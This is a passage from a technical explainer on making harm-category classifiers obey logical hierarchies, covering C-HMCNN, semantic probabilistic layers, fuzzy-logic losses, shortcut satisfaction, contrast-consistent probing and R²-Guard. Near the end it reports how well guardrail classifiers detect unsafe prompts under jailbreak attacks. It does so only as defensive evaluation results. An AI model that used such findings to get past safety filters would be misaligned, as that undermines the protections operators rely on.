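If both labels are "yes" and the child has the higher raw score, both terms of the loss depend on the child's score. Both terms push the child's head upwards, and the parent's head receives no push. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz call this delegation. The parent's head doesn't have to learn to recognise texts that the child's head already covers.

An experiment with a tiny network and two rectangles demonstrated this. Points in the small rectangle belonged to the child category, and points in either rectangle belonged to the parent. When the small rectangle lay inside the large one, the parent category was just the large rectangle, and the network learned it directly without delegating any of the child's points. It delegated all of those points when the rectangles were apart and 85% of them when the rectangles partly overlapped.

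Delegation makes good use of a small network, but it makes contradictions between raw scores a less reliable sign of errors. When a child's raw score is higher than its parent's, the reason may only be that the parent's head never learned to recognize that kind of text.

### Benchmark results

The 2020 experiments covered 20 datasets: 16 on gene function, two of medical images, one of microalgae images and one of emails from Enron. Each dataset had between 46 and 4,166 categories and at most 7,000 training examples. The experiments measured performance by the area under a precision-recall curve that pools all categories.

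C-HMCNN came first on 17 of the 20 datasets. Many of its margins over the strongest competitor, a neural network called HMCN-F, were small. It scored 0.195 against HMCN-F's 0.193 on one gene dataset, and 0.756 against 0.724 on the emails. The margin was much larger on the microalgae images, at 0.758 against 0.530.

The researchers removed parts of the method in two sets of ablations, which help show where the gain came from. Both sets used eight of the gene datasets.

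| Average score | Ordinary network, repaired afterwards | Layer with ordinary loss | Layer with modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 paper (repair lowers the child) | 0.225 | 0.237 | 0.241 |
| 2021 paper (repair raises the parent) | 0.244 | 0.242 | 0.264 |

In the 2021 comparison, all three networks used the same maximum. Including it in training helped only when the loss was also modified. The modified loss also made training more reliable. On an artificial problem with nine nested categories, the worst of ten runs scored 0.964 with the modified loss and 0.871 with the ordinary one.

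Gene data, with its thousands of categories and few examples, differs greatly from moderation data, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to what to expect on moderation tasks. The guarantee of coherent scores still applies to safety classifiers, because it follows from the arithmetic.

Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues (2026), in *GHiML*, a study of seafloor photographs, call C-HMCNN the predominant framework for hierarchies of this kind. They used it in every network in their main comparison, so their results don't show whether it beats the alternatives. They also chose a separate threshold for each category, requiring that no parent's threshold exceed a descendant's. Without this condition, C-HMCNN's coherent scores could still produce contradictory verdicts.

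### Rules beyond parent and child

In 2021 Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extended the method to rules of the form "if these categories are present and those are absent, then this one is present". The layer takes the score of each category that should be present and 1 − score for each that should be absent, and uses the lowest of these values as the score for the "if" part, which is the Gödel version of "and". It then raises the score of the category in the "then" part to at least that value.

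Suppose a developer adds the category "other self-harm", with the rule that self-harm content without instructions must belong to it. The raw scores are 0.6 for self-harm, 0.2 for instructions and 0.3 for "other". The "if" part of the rule has a score of min(0.6, 1 − 0.2) = 0.6, so the network raises the score for "other" to 0.6.

Ordinary cross-entropy again gives some gradients the wrong sign. If the text contains instructions and the "other" label is "no", cross-entropy lowers the self-harm score even though self-harm is present. The extended version of the modified loss raises both the self-harm and instructions scores.

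Every rule must conclude that a category is present, so the layer can only raise scores. Developers can't use it to stop two mutually exclusive categories from appearing together, because that would require lowering one category's score. The method also excludes rules that each depend on the negation of the other's conclusion. With "not safe implies unsafe" and "not unsafe implies safe", a text with low raw scores for both categories could be labeled both safe and unsafe.

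The layer can also raise a score further than probability theory requires. For example, a rule may define a response as harmful if the prompt is harmful and the response fulfils it. With scores of 0.7 for a harmful prompt and 0.6 for fulfilment, probability theory requires a harm score of at least 0.3 for the response. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is 0.42. The layer makes the response's score at least 0.6, which keeps the verdicts consistent at a threshold of 0.5 but may overstate the risk.

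The researchers tested this version on 16 datasets of text, images, music and genes, with between 1 and 344 rules each. They extracted the rules automatically from the data, so the rules were patterns in the data rather than true by definition. The method had the best average rank on all six measures against four other classifiers, each with the same repair applied afterwards. Compared with its own base network with that repair, it improved average precision on 11 datasets, but never by more than 0.012.

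### Scoring the child given the parent

Another way to guarantee the rule is to change what the child's head predicts. Instead of estimating the probability of instructions directly, the head estimates the probability of instructions if the text is self-harm content. The network then multiplies:

child = parent × child given parent

Multiplying a parent score of 0.4 by a conditional score of 0.9 gives a child score of 0.36. The conditional score is at most 1, so the child score can't exceed the parent score.

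This design also needs a suitable loss. Suppose the parent scores 0.8 and the conditional head 0.9, so the child scores 0.72, but the text contains no instructions, so the correct labels are "yes" for the parent and "no" for the child. With a separate cross-entropy term for each category, the derivative of the loss with respect to the parent's score is −1/0.8 + 0.9/0.28 = +1.96. Training therefore lowers the parent's score, although its label is "yes". The developer can avoid this by training on the probability of the correct combination of labels. Here that combination is "parent only", which has probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.9), and increasing it raises the parent's score and lowers the conditional score.

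The two designs spread errors in opposite directions. When the network multiplies scores, a parent that misses a text makes the child miss it too. If self-harm scores 0.1, self-harm instructions can't score more than 0.1, however explicit they are. In C-HMCNN, a false alarm from a child raises the parent's score. If ten children each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts, independently of one another, the parent raises one on at least 9.6%.

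### Renormalising over the permitted worlds

Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, use a more general design from 2022, the semantic probabilistic layer. It accepts any rules that combine yes-or-no statements with "and", "or" and "not", including mutual exclusion. The layer gives every forbidden world a probability of zero and divides the rest by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1:

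p(world) = q(world) / Z for permitted worlds, and 0 for forbidden ones

Here q is the probability that the network assigns to a world before the rules apply. In the running example, if we treat the heads as independent, Z is 0.58, as in the semantic loss.

| World | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Parent only | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Child only | 0.42 | 0 |

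The child's new score is 0.48, and the parent's is 0.48 + 0.21 = 0.69. The layer computes Z with the same kind of compiled circuit that semantic loss uses, so the amount of computation again depends on the size of the circuit.

Semantic loss is −ln Z, so it pushes Z towards 1. The layer's training loss is −ln(q/Z) for the correct world, which equals the ordinary cross-entropy minus the semantic loss. Training with the layer therefore doesn't push the raw scores towards obeying the rule, because dividing by Z corrects them anyway. This means that, as with delegation in C-HMCNN, raw scores that break the rule are weak evidence of a mistake.

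Labels that break a rule are a more serious problem here than in C-HMCNN. The layer gives them a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite, so developers have to correct or remove them before training.

### Four repairs and their verdicts

Each of these methods suggests a way to repair contradictory scores, which developers can also apply to a network after training. The table applies four of these repairs to the running example, with a threshold of 0.5 for both categories.

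| Repair | Child score | Parent score | Child verdict | Parent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| Raise the parent to the child | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Lower the child to the parent | 0.40 | 0.40 | No | No |
| Move to the nearest coherent point | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| Condition on the rule | 0.48 | 0.69 | No | Yes |

The nearest coherent point is the pair of scores that obeys the rule with the smallest total squared change. If one parent and one child conflict, both scores become the average of the two. If the labels obey the rule, this repair can't worsen the combined Brier score.

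All four repairs produce coherent scores, so the rule is no basis for choosing among them, but they affect users differently. If an operator blocks only self-harm instructions, lowering the child or conditioning on the rule lets through a text that the raw scores would have blocked. If an operator blocks all self-harm content, every repair except lowering the child blocks a text that the raw scores would have missed.

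The differences grow when the heads disagree more strongly. Suppose the child scores 0.90 and the parent 0.05, perhaps because the instructions use technical language that the broader parent head doesn't recognise. Raising the parent gives 0.90 for both categories, moving to the nearest coherent point gives 0.475 for both, conditioning gives 0.31 for the child and 0.34 for the parent, and lowering the child gives 0.05 for both. Only raising the parent flags the text. But if the child's high score were a false alarm, raising the parent would also be the only repair that blocked a harmless text.

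Choosing a repair is therefore a safety decision about which head to trust and which error is worse. A developer who considers the parent's head more reliable can give it more weight when finding the nearest coherent point. With three times the weight on the parent, both scores in the running example become 0.475, and both verdicts become "no".

The same probabilities can also give different verdicts, depending on how the system converts them. After conditioning on the rule, the most probable single world is "child and parent", at 0.48. A system that outputs the most probable world, as Bortolotti and colleagues' does, therefore reports both categories. A system that compares each category's score with 0.5 reports only the parent.

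### Guarantees compared with penalties

Bortolotti and colleagues mainly studied whether language models can translate written rules into formal logic, but their experiments also compare two ways of applying the rules. On 18 tasks, they trained the same base network without rules, with semantic loss, which penalizes breaking the rules, and with a semantic probabilistic layer, which guarantees that predictions obey them. The table shows results for six of the tasks, using the correct rules. Consistency is the share of test predictions that obey all the rules, so it is 100% for the layer by construction.

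| Task | Consistency, no rules | Consistency, semantic loss | F1, no rules | F1, semantic loss | F1, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 6% | 88% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Abstract figures | 19% | 21% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Driving scenes | 65% | 81% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 63% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Warcraft paths | 86% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

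Semantic loss reached 100% consistency, after rounding, on only two of the 18 tasks, and on both the network without rules was already at 99% or above. The researchers fixed the weight of the semantic loss at 1, so tuning it might have produced better results.

The layer guaranteed consistency, often without reducing accuracy. Its F1 was higher than that of the network without rules on eight tasks, the same on seven and lower on three. The largest drop was on CIFAR-100, from 0.52 to 0.35. Predictions that obey the rules can still be wrong. On Sudoku, all of the layer's predictions were consistent, but its F1 was 0.79, below the 0.85 that semantic loss achieved with only 23% consistency.

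A guarantee is riskier when the rule is wrong. On a second task with abstract figures, one language model wrote a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid answers. With the layer, this formula reduced F1 by 0.11 compared with the correct rules. With semantic loss, F1 was 0.05 lower than with no rules. Given vaguer descriptions, two other language models wrote equally strict formulas for this task, and the layer's F1 fell by 0.36 and 0.26.

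Formulas that were too permissive did little harm. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, two such formulas allowed about 19 times as many answers as they should have and reduced the layer's F1 by 0.06 to 0.07. But formulas equivalent to the correct one reduced it just as much, so the extra answers had no visible effect.

A hard layer therefore suits rules that are true by definition. If a developer enforces a more doubtful rule, such as "self-harm intent implies self-harm", and the rule has exceptions, the classifier will get at least one label wrong on every exception, however much training data it sees.

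## Can a model satisfy a rule without learning what it means?

A classifier that never predicts the child category always satisfies the rule "child implies parent", even if it hasn't learned to recognise either category. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this shortcut satisfaction in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. The model meets the rule in one easy way, even for texts where that way gives the wrong answer.

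When a harm is rare, the usual measures barely reflect the failure. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains self-harm instructions. A head that scores every text close to zero has a recall, the share of harmful texts it catches, of zero. Yet it classifies 99.99% of texts correctly, has a nearly perfect Brier score and is always consistent with its parent.

### Which score the loss changes

The product loss, −ln(1 − a + ab), tends to push a network towards this shortcut when scores are low. Take an unlabelled text that scores a = 0.3 for the child and b = 0.1 for the parent. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.315, and its derivatives are 1.23 for the child's score and −0.41 for the parent's. Training changes each score through the head's raw output, or logit, and a score p responds to its logit at the rate p(1 − p). That gives

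- child's logit: 1.23 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.26, downwards
- parent's logit: 0.41 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.04, upwards

The push on the child's logit is seven times the push on the parent's. In general the ratio is (1 − a)/b, so the formula mostly lowers the child's logit when the two scores add up to less than 1 and mostly raises the parent's when they add up to more. In the earlier example, the scores were 0.7 and 0.4, so the ratio was 0.75 and the parent's logit moved more.

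If training could move the two logits independently, the scores would meet at about 0.115. The product loss also penalises coherent scores, so training would keep moving them, and when the child had fallen to 0.05 the parent would have risen only to about 0.13. An operator using a threshold of 0.2 to catch a rare harm would have flagged this text before the consistency training but would miss it afterwards.

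Labels discourage the model from satisfying the rule by lowering the child's score, but unlabelled text can outweigh them. A labelled example of self-harm instructions with a child score of 0.3 pushes the child's logit up by 0.70. With a weight of 1 on the constraint loss, three similar unlabelled texts together push it down by 0.78. The rarest and most severe categories are most at risk because they have few labelled examples and their heads tend to give low scores.

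Other losses divide the correction between child and parent differently. On the same text, the hinge pushes the child's logit down by 0.21 and the parent's up by 0.09, and it stops once the scores are coherent. The product residuum pushes the child's logit down by 0.70 and the parent's up by 0.90. Renormalising over the permitted worlds, like the product loss, lowers the child more than it raises the parent. In one step, it moves the child's score from 0.3 to 0.04 and the parent's from 0.1 to 0.14, although the renormalising layer's training loss uses labels, which can correct the heads.

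### When lowering the child is right

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) provides the best evidence against having the loss raise the parent's score instead. It considers the rule "all ravens are black" and a model that reports a raven that isn't black. The supervisor can accept that the object is a raven and correct the colour (modus ponens), or accept the colour and conclude that the object isn't a raven (modus tollens). The supervisor can also distrust both reports, or accept an exception to the rule. Far more objects are neither black nor ravens than are ravens, so concluding that the object isn't a raven is usually the best guess. For harm categories, this corresponds to lowering the child's score.

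The same three researchers tested the idea in a shorter paper, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020). They trained a network on handwritten digits with 1% of the labels and added rules such as "if both images are zeros, they show the same digit". They then used the hidden labels to check what share of the total gradient pushed the network in the right direction.

| Translation of "implies" | Share of push on the "then" part | Correct, "then" part | Correct, "if" part | Digit accuracy |
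|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | – | – | – | 95.0% |
| Product, "not A, or B" | 8% | 85% | 99% | 96.9% |
| Łukasiewicz | 50% | 3% | 97% | 97.0% |
| Product residuum | 86% | 1% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Gödel residuum | 100% | 7% | – | 90.6% |

The two residuums mainly adjusted the "then" part of the rules, nearly always in the wrong direction, and did worse than training without rules. The researchers concluded that future work should use modus tollens reasoning.

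The 99% looks less impressive next to the base rate. Two random digits are both zeros in about 1% of pairs, so a method that always answered "not both zeros" would be right 99% of the time. Van Krieken and colleagues treat 99% as the level a loss must exceed before they can be confident it beats guessing. For a harm found in one text in 10,000, lowering the child's score would be right 99.99% of the time, and every error would fall on a text the head is meant to catch. Digit accuracy counts all classes about equally, so the experiment can't measure the damage from such errors.

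This problem is also separate from the gradient defects of fuzzy operators that *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) lists. When the scores are 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient of the product loss reaches both of them and neither vanishes nor explodes.

### Letting the data choose how to meet the rule

Li, Liu and colleagues demonstrated the shortcut on handwritten digits. They removed the label from every six in the training data and instead supplied the rule that an image is a six if it looks like a nine when rotated by 180 degrees. A network can satisfy this rule by recognising sixes or by never classifying a rotated six as a nine.

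| Training | All digits, accuracy | Rotated six not read as nine | Six read as six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Their method | 98.8% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

With semantic loss and DL2, the networks satisfied the rule on more than 90% of sixes but recognised none of them. The violation rate alone would have suggested a large improvement.

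Their method gives each part of a rule its own adjustable weight, called a dual variable. Single statements cost the same as in DL2, but for statements joined by "or", with costs S₁, S₂ and so on, the total cost is

min over τ of (τ₁S₁ + τ₂S₂ + …), where the weights τ are at least 0 and add up to 1

For "and", a maximum replaces the minimum. Training adjusts the network and the "or" weights to lower the loss, and adjusts the "and" weights to raise it, so that the "and" weights concentrate on the worst violation.

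The harm rule again takes the form "the child's score is 0, or the parent's score is 1". If the child scores 0.3 and the parent 0.1, the penalties for the two statements are 0.3 and 0.9. The weights start at 0.5 each, so training adjusts both heads at first. The weights then drift towards the statement with the lower penalty, which here is that the child's score is 0. If labelled examples meanwhile teach the parent head to score this text at 0.9, the second penalty falls to 0.1 and the weights move towards that statement instead. Dual variables therefore delay the choice until the labelled data has had time to affect it, but they don't rule out the shortcut. In the digit task, labelled nines probably affected the choice by keeping the network confident that a rotated six looks like a nine, so that denying this carried a high penalty.

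The second part of the method removes the need to choose a weight for the constraint loss. It treats the size of the rule violation, μ, as the mean of a probability distribution with spread δ, and trains the network to bring that distribution close to one in which the violation is always zero. Apart from a normalising term, this adds ln δ + μ²/(2δ²) to the loss for each example. After every step, the algorithm resets δ² to the average violation. An average violation of 0.5 gives μ² a weight of 1, and an average of 0.05 gives it a weight of 10, so the weight increases as violations shrink. A floor of 0.01 on δ² caps the weight at 50.

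Three further experiments compared the method with DL2 and other constraint losses:

- Handwritten formulas, with the rule that two operators can't stand side by side. With labels for 2% of the training data, the share of correct results rose from 57.4% without the rule to 65.1%, and rule satisfaction rose from 64.0% to 82.4%. DL2 reached 62.9% and 57.5%.
- Shortest distances in a graph, with the rules that distance is symmetric and that a detour can't be shorter. The mean squared error fell from 8.90 to 7.09. DL2 raised satisfaction from 43.9% to 65.3%, but its error grew to 14.21.
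- CIFAR-100 images, with the rule that each broad class has a total probability of 0 or 100%. On one of three networks, satisfaction rose from 48.5% to 87.2%, against 78.4% with DL2. Accuracy was also higher than with the other losses on all three networks.

An attempt to repeat the main result failed. In July 2026, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, by Takemura and Inoue, reran the task with the missing six. The method with dual variables recognised 0.0% of sixes, compared with the 97.7% its developers reported. Takemura and Inoue used 10,000 training samples and five passes through the data, which may be too little training for a method that relies on weights shifting gradually. They don't investigate the difference, so the remedy is promising but unreliable on present evidence.

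Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92.3% of sixes. It converts the rule into a value that rises when the network classifies the rotated image as a nine but doesn't classify the original as a six, and it trains that value towards zero. They credit the direct link between each network output and one logical statement, which they say forces outputs close to 0 or 1. This explanation seems incomplete, because the paper's formula sets the value to the nine score minus the six score, or zero if that is negative, so two scores of 0.5 also satisfy it. NeurASP, an older system with the same kind of direct link, recognised no sixes, and Takemura and Inoue accept that the link alone isn't enough. When they hid the nines instead, their method recognised 65.6% of them. DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, did better on both tasks, recognising 97.7% of sixes and 96.2% of nines.

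### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A network can also apply a rule to concepts it has learned incorrectly and still reach the right final answer. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, though Takemura and Inoue call it a "cognition shortcut". It differs from shortcut satisfaction, where a head stops activating and the rule is never triggered, because the heads are active but respond to the wrong things.

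Suppose a developer labels texts only as safe or unsafe and adds the rule that a text is unsafe if it contains violence or self-harm. The violence head could learn to detect self-harm, and the self-harm head to detect violence. The overall verdict would be right on every text, and the scores would never break the rule. But a system that used these scores to refer self-harm cases to a crisis line would refer the violent ones instead.

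MNIST-Half, a test that Takemura and Inoue use, shows the same problem with sums. The network sees two images of digits and learns only from their total. The training data has four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four totals right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. So does one that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Only one of the three possible readings is correct, and more training on these sums would not identify it.

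In principle, adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 removes the ambiguity, because it fixes the 2 and therefore the 3 and the 4. Digit accuracy with NeurASP rose from 41.1% to 97.4%. With Takemura and Inoue's method, it rose from 41.1% to 68.3%, then reached 99.5% after they added two more sums. With semantic loss, it stayed at 19.1%, about the level of guessing among five digits, and was only 27.1% with all the sums. The rules therefore have to identify the right concepts here, but even when they do, some training methods fail to find those concepts.

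A developer can counter shortcut satisfaction by adding positive examples of the child category, reducing the weight on unlabelled text, or choosing a loss that pushes the child category's score less. None of these would fix the swapped heads, which requires separate labels for violence and self-harm or another rule that treats the two differently.

### Looking for truth through consistency alone

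Contrast-consistent search tests how much consistency can teach with no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a language model represents as true, even when its output is false. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing each one. They subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and did the same for "No", so that the last word wouldn't give the two groups away. Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability, to minimise

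[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues added wrongly answered questions to the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so they scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

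Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent in this way. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is also 0. A probe that detects whether a question has an even number of letters can therefore achieve zero loss, just like one that detects the truth.

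A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be made to match any target feature by replacing p with 1 − p on every question where the probe's answer differs from the target. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1. The loss is unchanged if its second term treats high and low probabilities alike, as it does in a corrected version of the loss.

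The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be simple or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative dropped to 50%, and many identified the added word perfectly. When each prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The researchers note, however, that a probe might only have detected whether two words matched. Probes trained with labels worked well in every experiment.

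Consistency may also have contributed little to the original success. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons, which found that a standard method with no consistency term was 97–98% as effective in Burns and colleagues' results. That method finds the direction in which activations vary most. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) tested modified objectives and improved accuracy, even though the probes' outputs clustered around 0.5, which makes them hard to interpret as probabilities of truth.

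Defenders of the approach have two main replies. Burns suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many groups, and each group's beliefs are internally consistent. The other reply is to remove distracting features first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the statements, and that the next most prominent may not be knowledge. Its method normalises each cluster of activations separately, which could remove the effect of "Banana" and "Shed" but cannot separate what a model represents as true from what it represents as Alice's opinion.

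### What labelled data must supply

Farquhar and colleagues' construction also applies to harm categories. Suppose the parent and child heads both score 1 for any text with a question mark and 0 for any other text. The scores are always coherent, and the hinge, product and semantic losses are all exactly zero, so only labels can teach the heads to detect self-harm.

Rules can add to the information a model gets from labels, but only in the directions the logic allows. Li, Liu and colleagues' network learned to recognise sixes without any labelled sixes because the rule let it infer them from labelled nines. The rule "child implies parent" also lets some labels determine others. A text labelled as self-harm instructions must be self-harm, and a text labelled as not self-harm can't be self-harm instructions. But no parent label, positive or negative, yields a positive example of the child,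 so developers have to find or write those examples themselves.

Developers also need separate positive examples for testing, because neither the violation rate nor overall accuracy shows whether a head has stopped flagging anything. With 100 such examples and a recall of 80%, the recall estimate is accurate to within about 8 percentage points. If only one text in 10,000 is positive, finding 100 by random sampling would mean labelling about a million texts. Developers therefore have to search for likely cases, and the measured recall then depends on how they searched.

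## Does enforcing a hierarchy of harm categories help in practice?

Most of the evidence on logical rules comes from work on digits, genes and photographs. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) applied such rules to harm categories, and its conference version (Kang and Li, 2025) repeated the work with more classifiers. R²-Guard applies its rules to scores from classifiers that other developers have already trained, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard, without changing the classifiers. Its results therefore show whether a hierarchy helps to combine scores, but not whether training with one produces better classifiers.

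### How R²-Guard combines scores

R²-Guard starts with a score for each category and one for "unsafe". The 2025 version has 52 rules. In the 35 direct rules, a category implies "unsafe". The 17 indirect rules connect categories, for example "self-harm instructions implies self-harm". Each rule has a weight, and a higher weight makes violations less probable.

A Markov logic network turns the scores and weights into probabilities. It starts from q, the probability that a world has if the heads are independent, and multiplies it by a factor for the rules that the world obeys:

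F(world) = q(world) × exp(total weight of the rules that the world obeys)

The probability of a statement is the sum of F over the worlds where it is true, divided by the sum of F over all worlds. In the running example, the child scores 0.7 and the parent 0.4. The only rule is "child implies parent", with a weight of 2, so F is multiplied by exp(2) = 7.39 in the three worlds that obey it.

| World | Before | F | After |
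|---|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.28 | 2.07 | 0.44 |
| Parent only | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 1.33 | 0.28 |
| Child only | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The child's new score is 0.44 + 0.09 = 0.53, and the parent's is 0.44 + 0.19 = 0.63. A weight of 1 would give 0.59 and 0.54, which still break the rule, so coherence depends on the weight. In practice the weights are high. Kang and Li report an average of 5.57 after training on simulated scores, and that weight gives 0.48 and 0.69 in the example. To two decimals, these match the scores from a layer that excludes the forbidden world altogether.

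With 35 categories and "unsafe", there are 2³⁶ worlds, or about 69 billion. The faster version, which Kang and Li call a probabilistic circuit, groups categories that share rules. It works through one group at a time and passes the updated "unsafe" score to the next. Seven groups of five categories would need only 7 × 2⁶ = 448 worlds. The answer is the same as in the full network if no indirect rule connects two groups. In Kang and Li's measurements, this version cut the reasoning time from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per text with no loss of average performance.

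Developers can fit R²-Guard's weights to labelled texts or to simulated scores. The simulation draws category scores at random, discards sets that break a rule at a threshold of 0.5, and labels each remaining set "unsafe" if any score exceeds 0.5. Because the label depends only on the highest score, R²-Guard can't learn from the simulation which categories are more reliable. If the simulation draws all 35 scores at once, it will also label almost every set "unsafe".

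Fitting the weights may matter less than making them large. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the simulated weights reached an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.927, while a fixed weight of 10 for every rule reached 0.931. But weights from labelled texts did better than simulated ones on the two datasets where Kang and Li compared them.

### Why the rules raise the overall score

With these rules and positive weights, reasoning can never lower the "unsafe" score. If a text is unsafe, all the direct rules hold, whichever categories apply. If it is safe, every category that applies breaks a rule. None of the indirect rules mentions "unsafe", so they can't reverse this effect. With very large weights, the direct rules alone give

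odds after = odds before / Π (1 − p_i)

where the odds are the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe". Suppose a harmless text starts with an "unsafe" score of 0.10, and each of the 35 categories scores 0.07. The formula raises the "unsafe" score to 0.58, enough to block the text at a threshold of 0.5. The rise is so large because the network treats the category scores as independent evidence. In fact they overlap heavily. OpenAI, Llama Guard and Nvidia's Aegis each supply a self-harm score, and no rule connects the three.

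The indirect rules partly offset this. For a text with an initial "unsafe" score of 0.5 and our usual scores of 0.7 for the child and 0.4 for the parent, direct rules with very large weights raise "unsafe" to 0.85. Adding the rule "child implies parent" lowers it to 0.76. If the two category scores are swapped, so that they no longer conflict, the result is 0.83. Contradictory scores thus count as weaker evidence of harm than coherent ones, which may help to rank texts correctly. But it would be a mistake to discount contradictory scores when only the child's head detects instructions in technical language.

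### Results on ordinary text

The 2024 version combined three classifiers and reached an average AUPRC of 0.869 on six datasets. Taking the highest score from the same classifiers instead gave 0.816. The 2025 version used five classifiers, and the corresponding figures were 0.882 and 0.833.

AUPRC depends only on how a classifier ranks texts, so the improvement reflects better ranking, not just higher scores. Almost half of the improvement comes from one dataset, TwinSafety, where AUPRC rose from 0.642 to 0.781. Kang and Li built that dataset themselves from pairs of similar texts, one safe and one unsafe. The average gain on the other five datasets was about 0.03.

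Kang and Li credit the indirect rules with most of the gain. Direct rules alone raised the average from 0.833 to 0.841, and adding the indirect rules raised it to 0.882. With indirect rules alone, the average was only 0.436. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, because without direct rules the "unsafe" score should stay at its starting value, just as it does when all the weights are zero. But on OpenAI's dataset, AUPRC was 0.275 with only indirect rules and 0.854 with zero weights. The two experiments apparently used different starting scores, so it is less certain how much the indirect rules contributed.

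Taking the highest score is also a weak baseline because, at 0.833, it barely beat the best single classifier, a version of Aegis, at 0.831. A fairer test would compare the rules with an ordinary statistical model trained to combine the same scores, but the published comparison doesn't include one. With only OpenAI's category scores, however, R²-Guard's rules raised AUPRC from 0.870 to 0.907.

All these figures concern the overall verdict. They don't show whether scores for narrow categories, such as self-harm instructions, became more accurate, so they are of little use to an operator who acts on those categories.

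### Detection under attack

Kang and Li also tested the classifiers on jailbreak attacks, measuring the share of unsafe prompts that each system flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The averages were the same in both versions of the paper.

| System | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.883 | 0.747 |
| R²-Guard | 1.000 | 0.987 |

R²-Guard's detection fell far less under attack. But about half of its advantage existed before any attack, and higher scores would produce this kind of pattern even if the rules did nothing specific against attacks. If reasoning lifts a prompt's score from 0.6 to 0.9, an attack has to lower it much further to bring it below 0.5. Kang and Li explain the result differently, arguing that an attacker must lower the overall score while keeping the category scores consistent with the rules. The test can't separate these explanations. It contained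 only unsafe prompts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 1.000 throughout.

The AUPRC results only partly address this objection. They rule out a uniform rise in scores as the reason R²-Guard ranks ordinary text better. AUPRC also rose by about 0.02 on both XSTest and Overkill, two datasets with many harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words. But the results don't measure false alarms at the 0.5 threshold or cover text under attack. To settle the matter, researchers would need to count how many harmless prompts R²-Guard flags at that threshold, with and without attacks.

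The comparison also seems to understate the alternatives. Aegis flagged 0.895 of the prompts without attack and 0.833 under attack. Taking the highest score from a set of classifiers that included Aegis couldn't flag fewer, so the figures for that method probably come from the earlier set of three classifiers. Under two further attacks, which the main averages leave out, R²-Guard's detection rate fell to 0.58 and 0.37, compared with 0.83 and 0.30 for Aegis alone. Kang and Li suggest that some of the altered prompts in these two tests had become less harmful.

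### Hi-Guard and the path through the hierarchy

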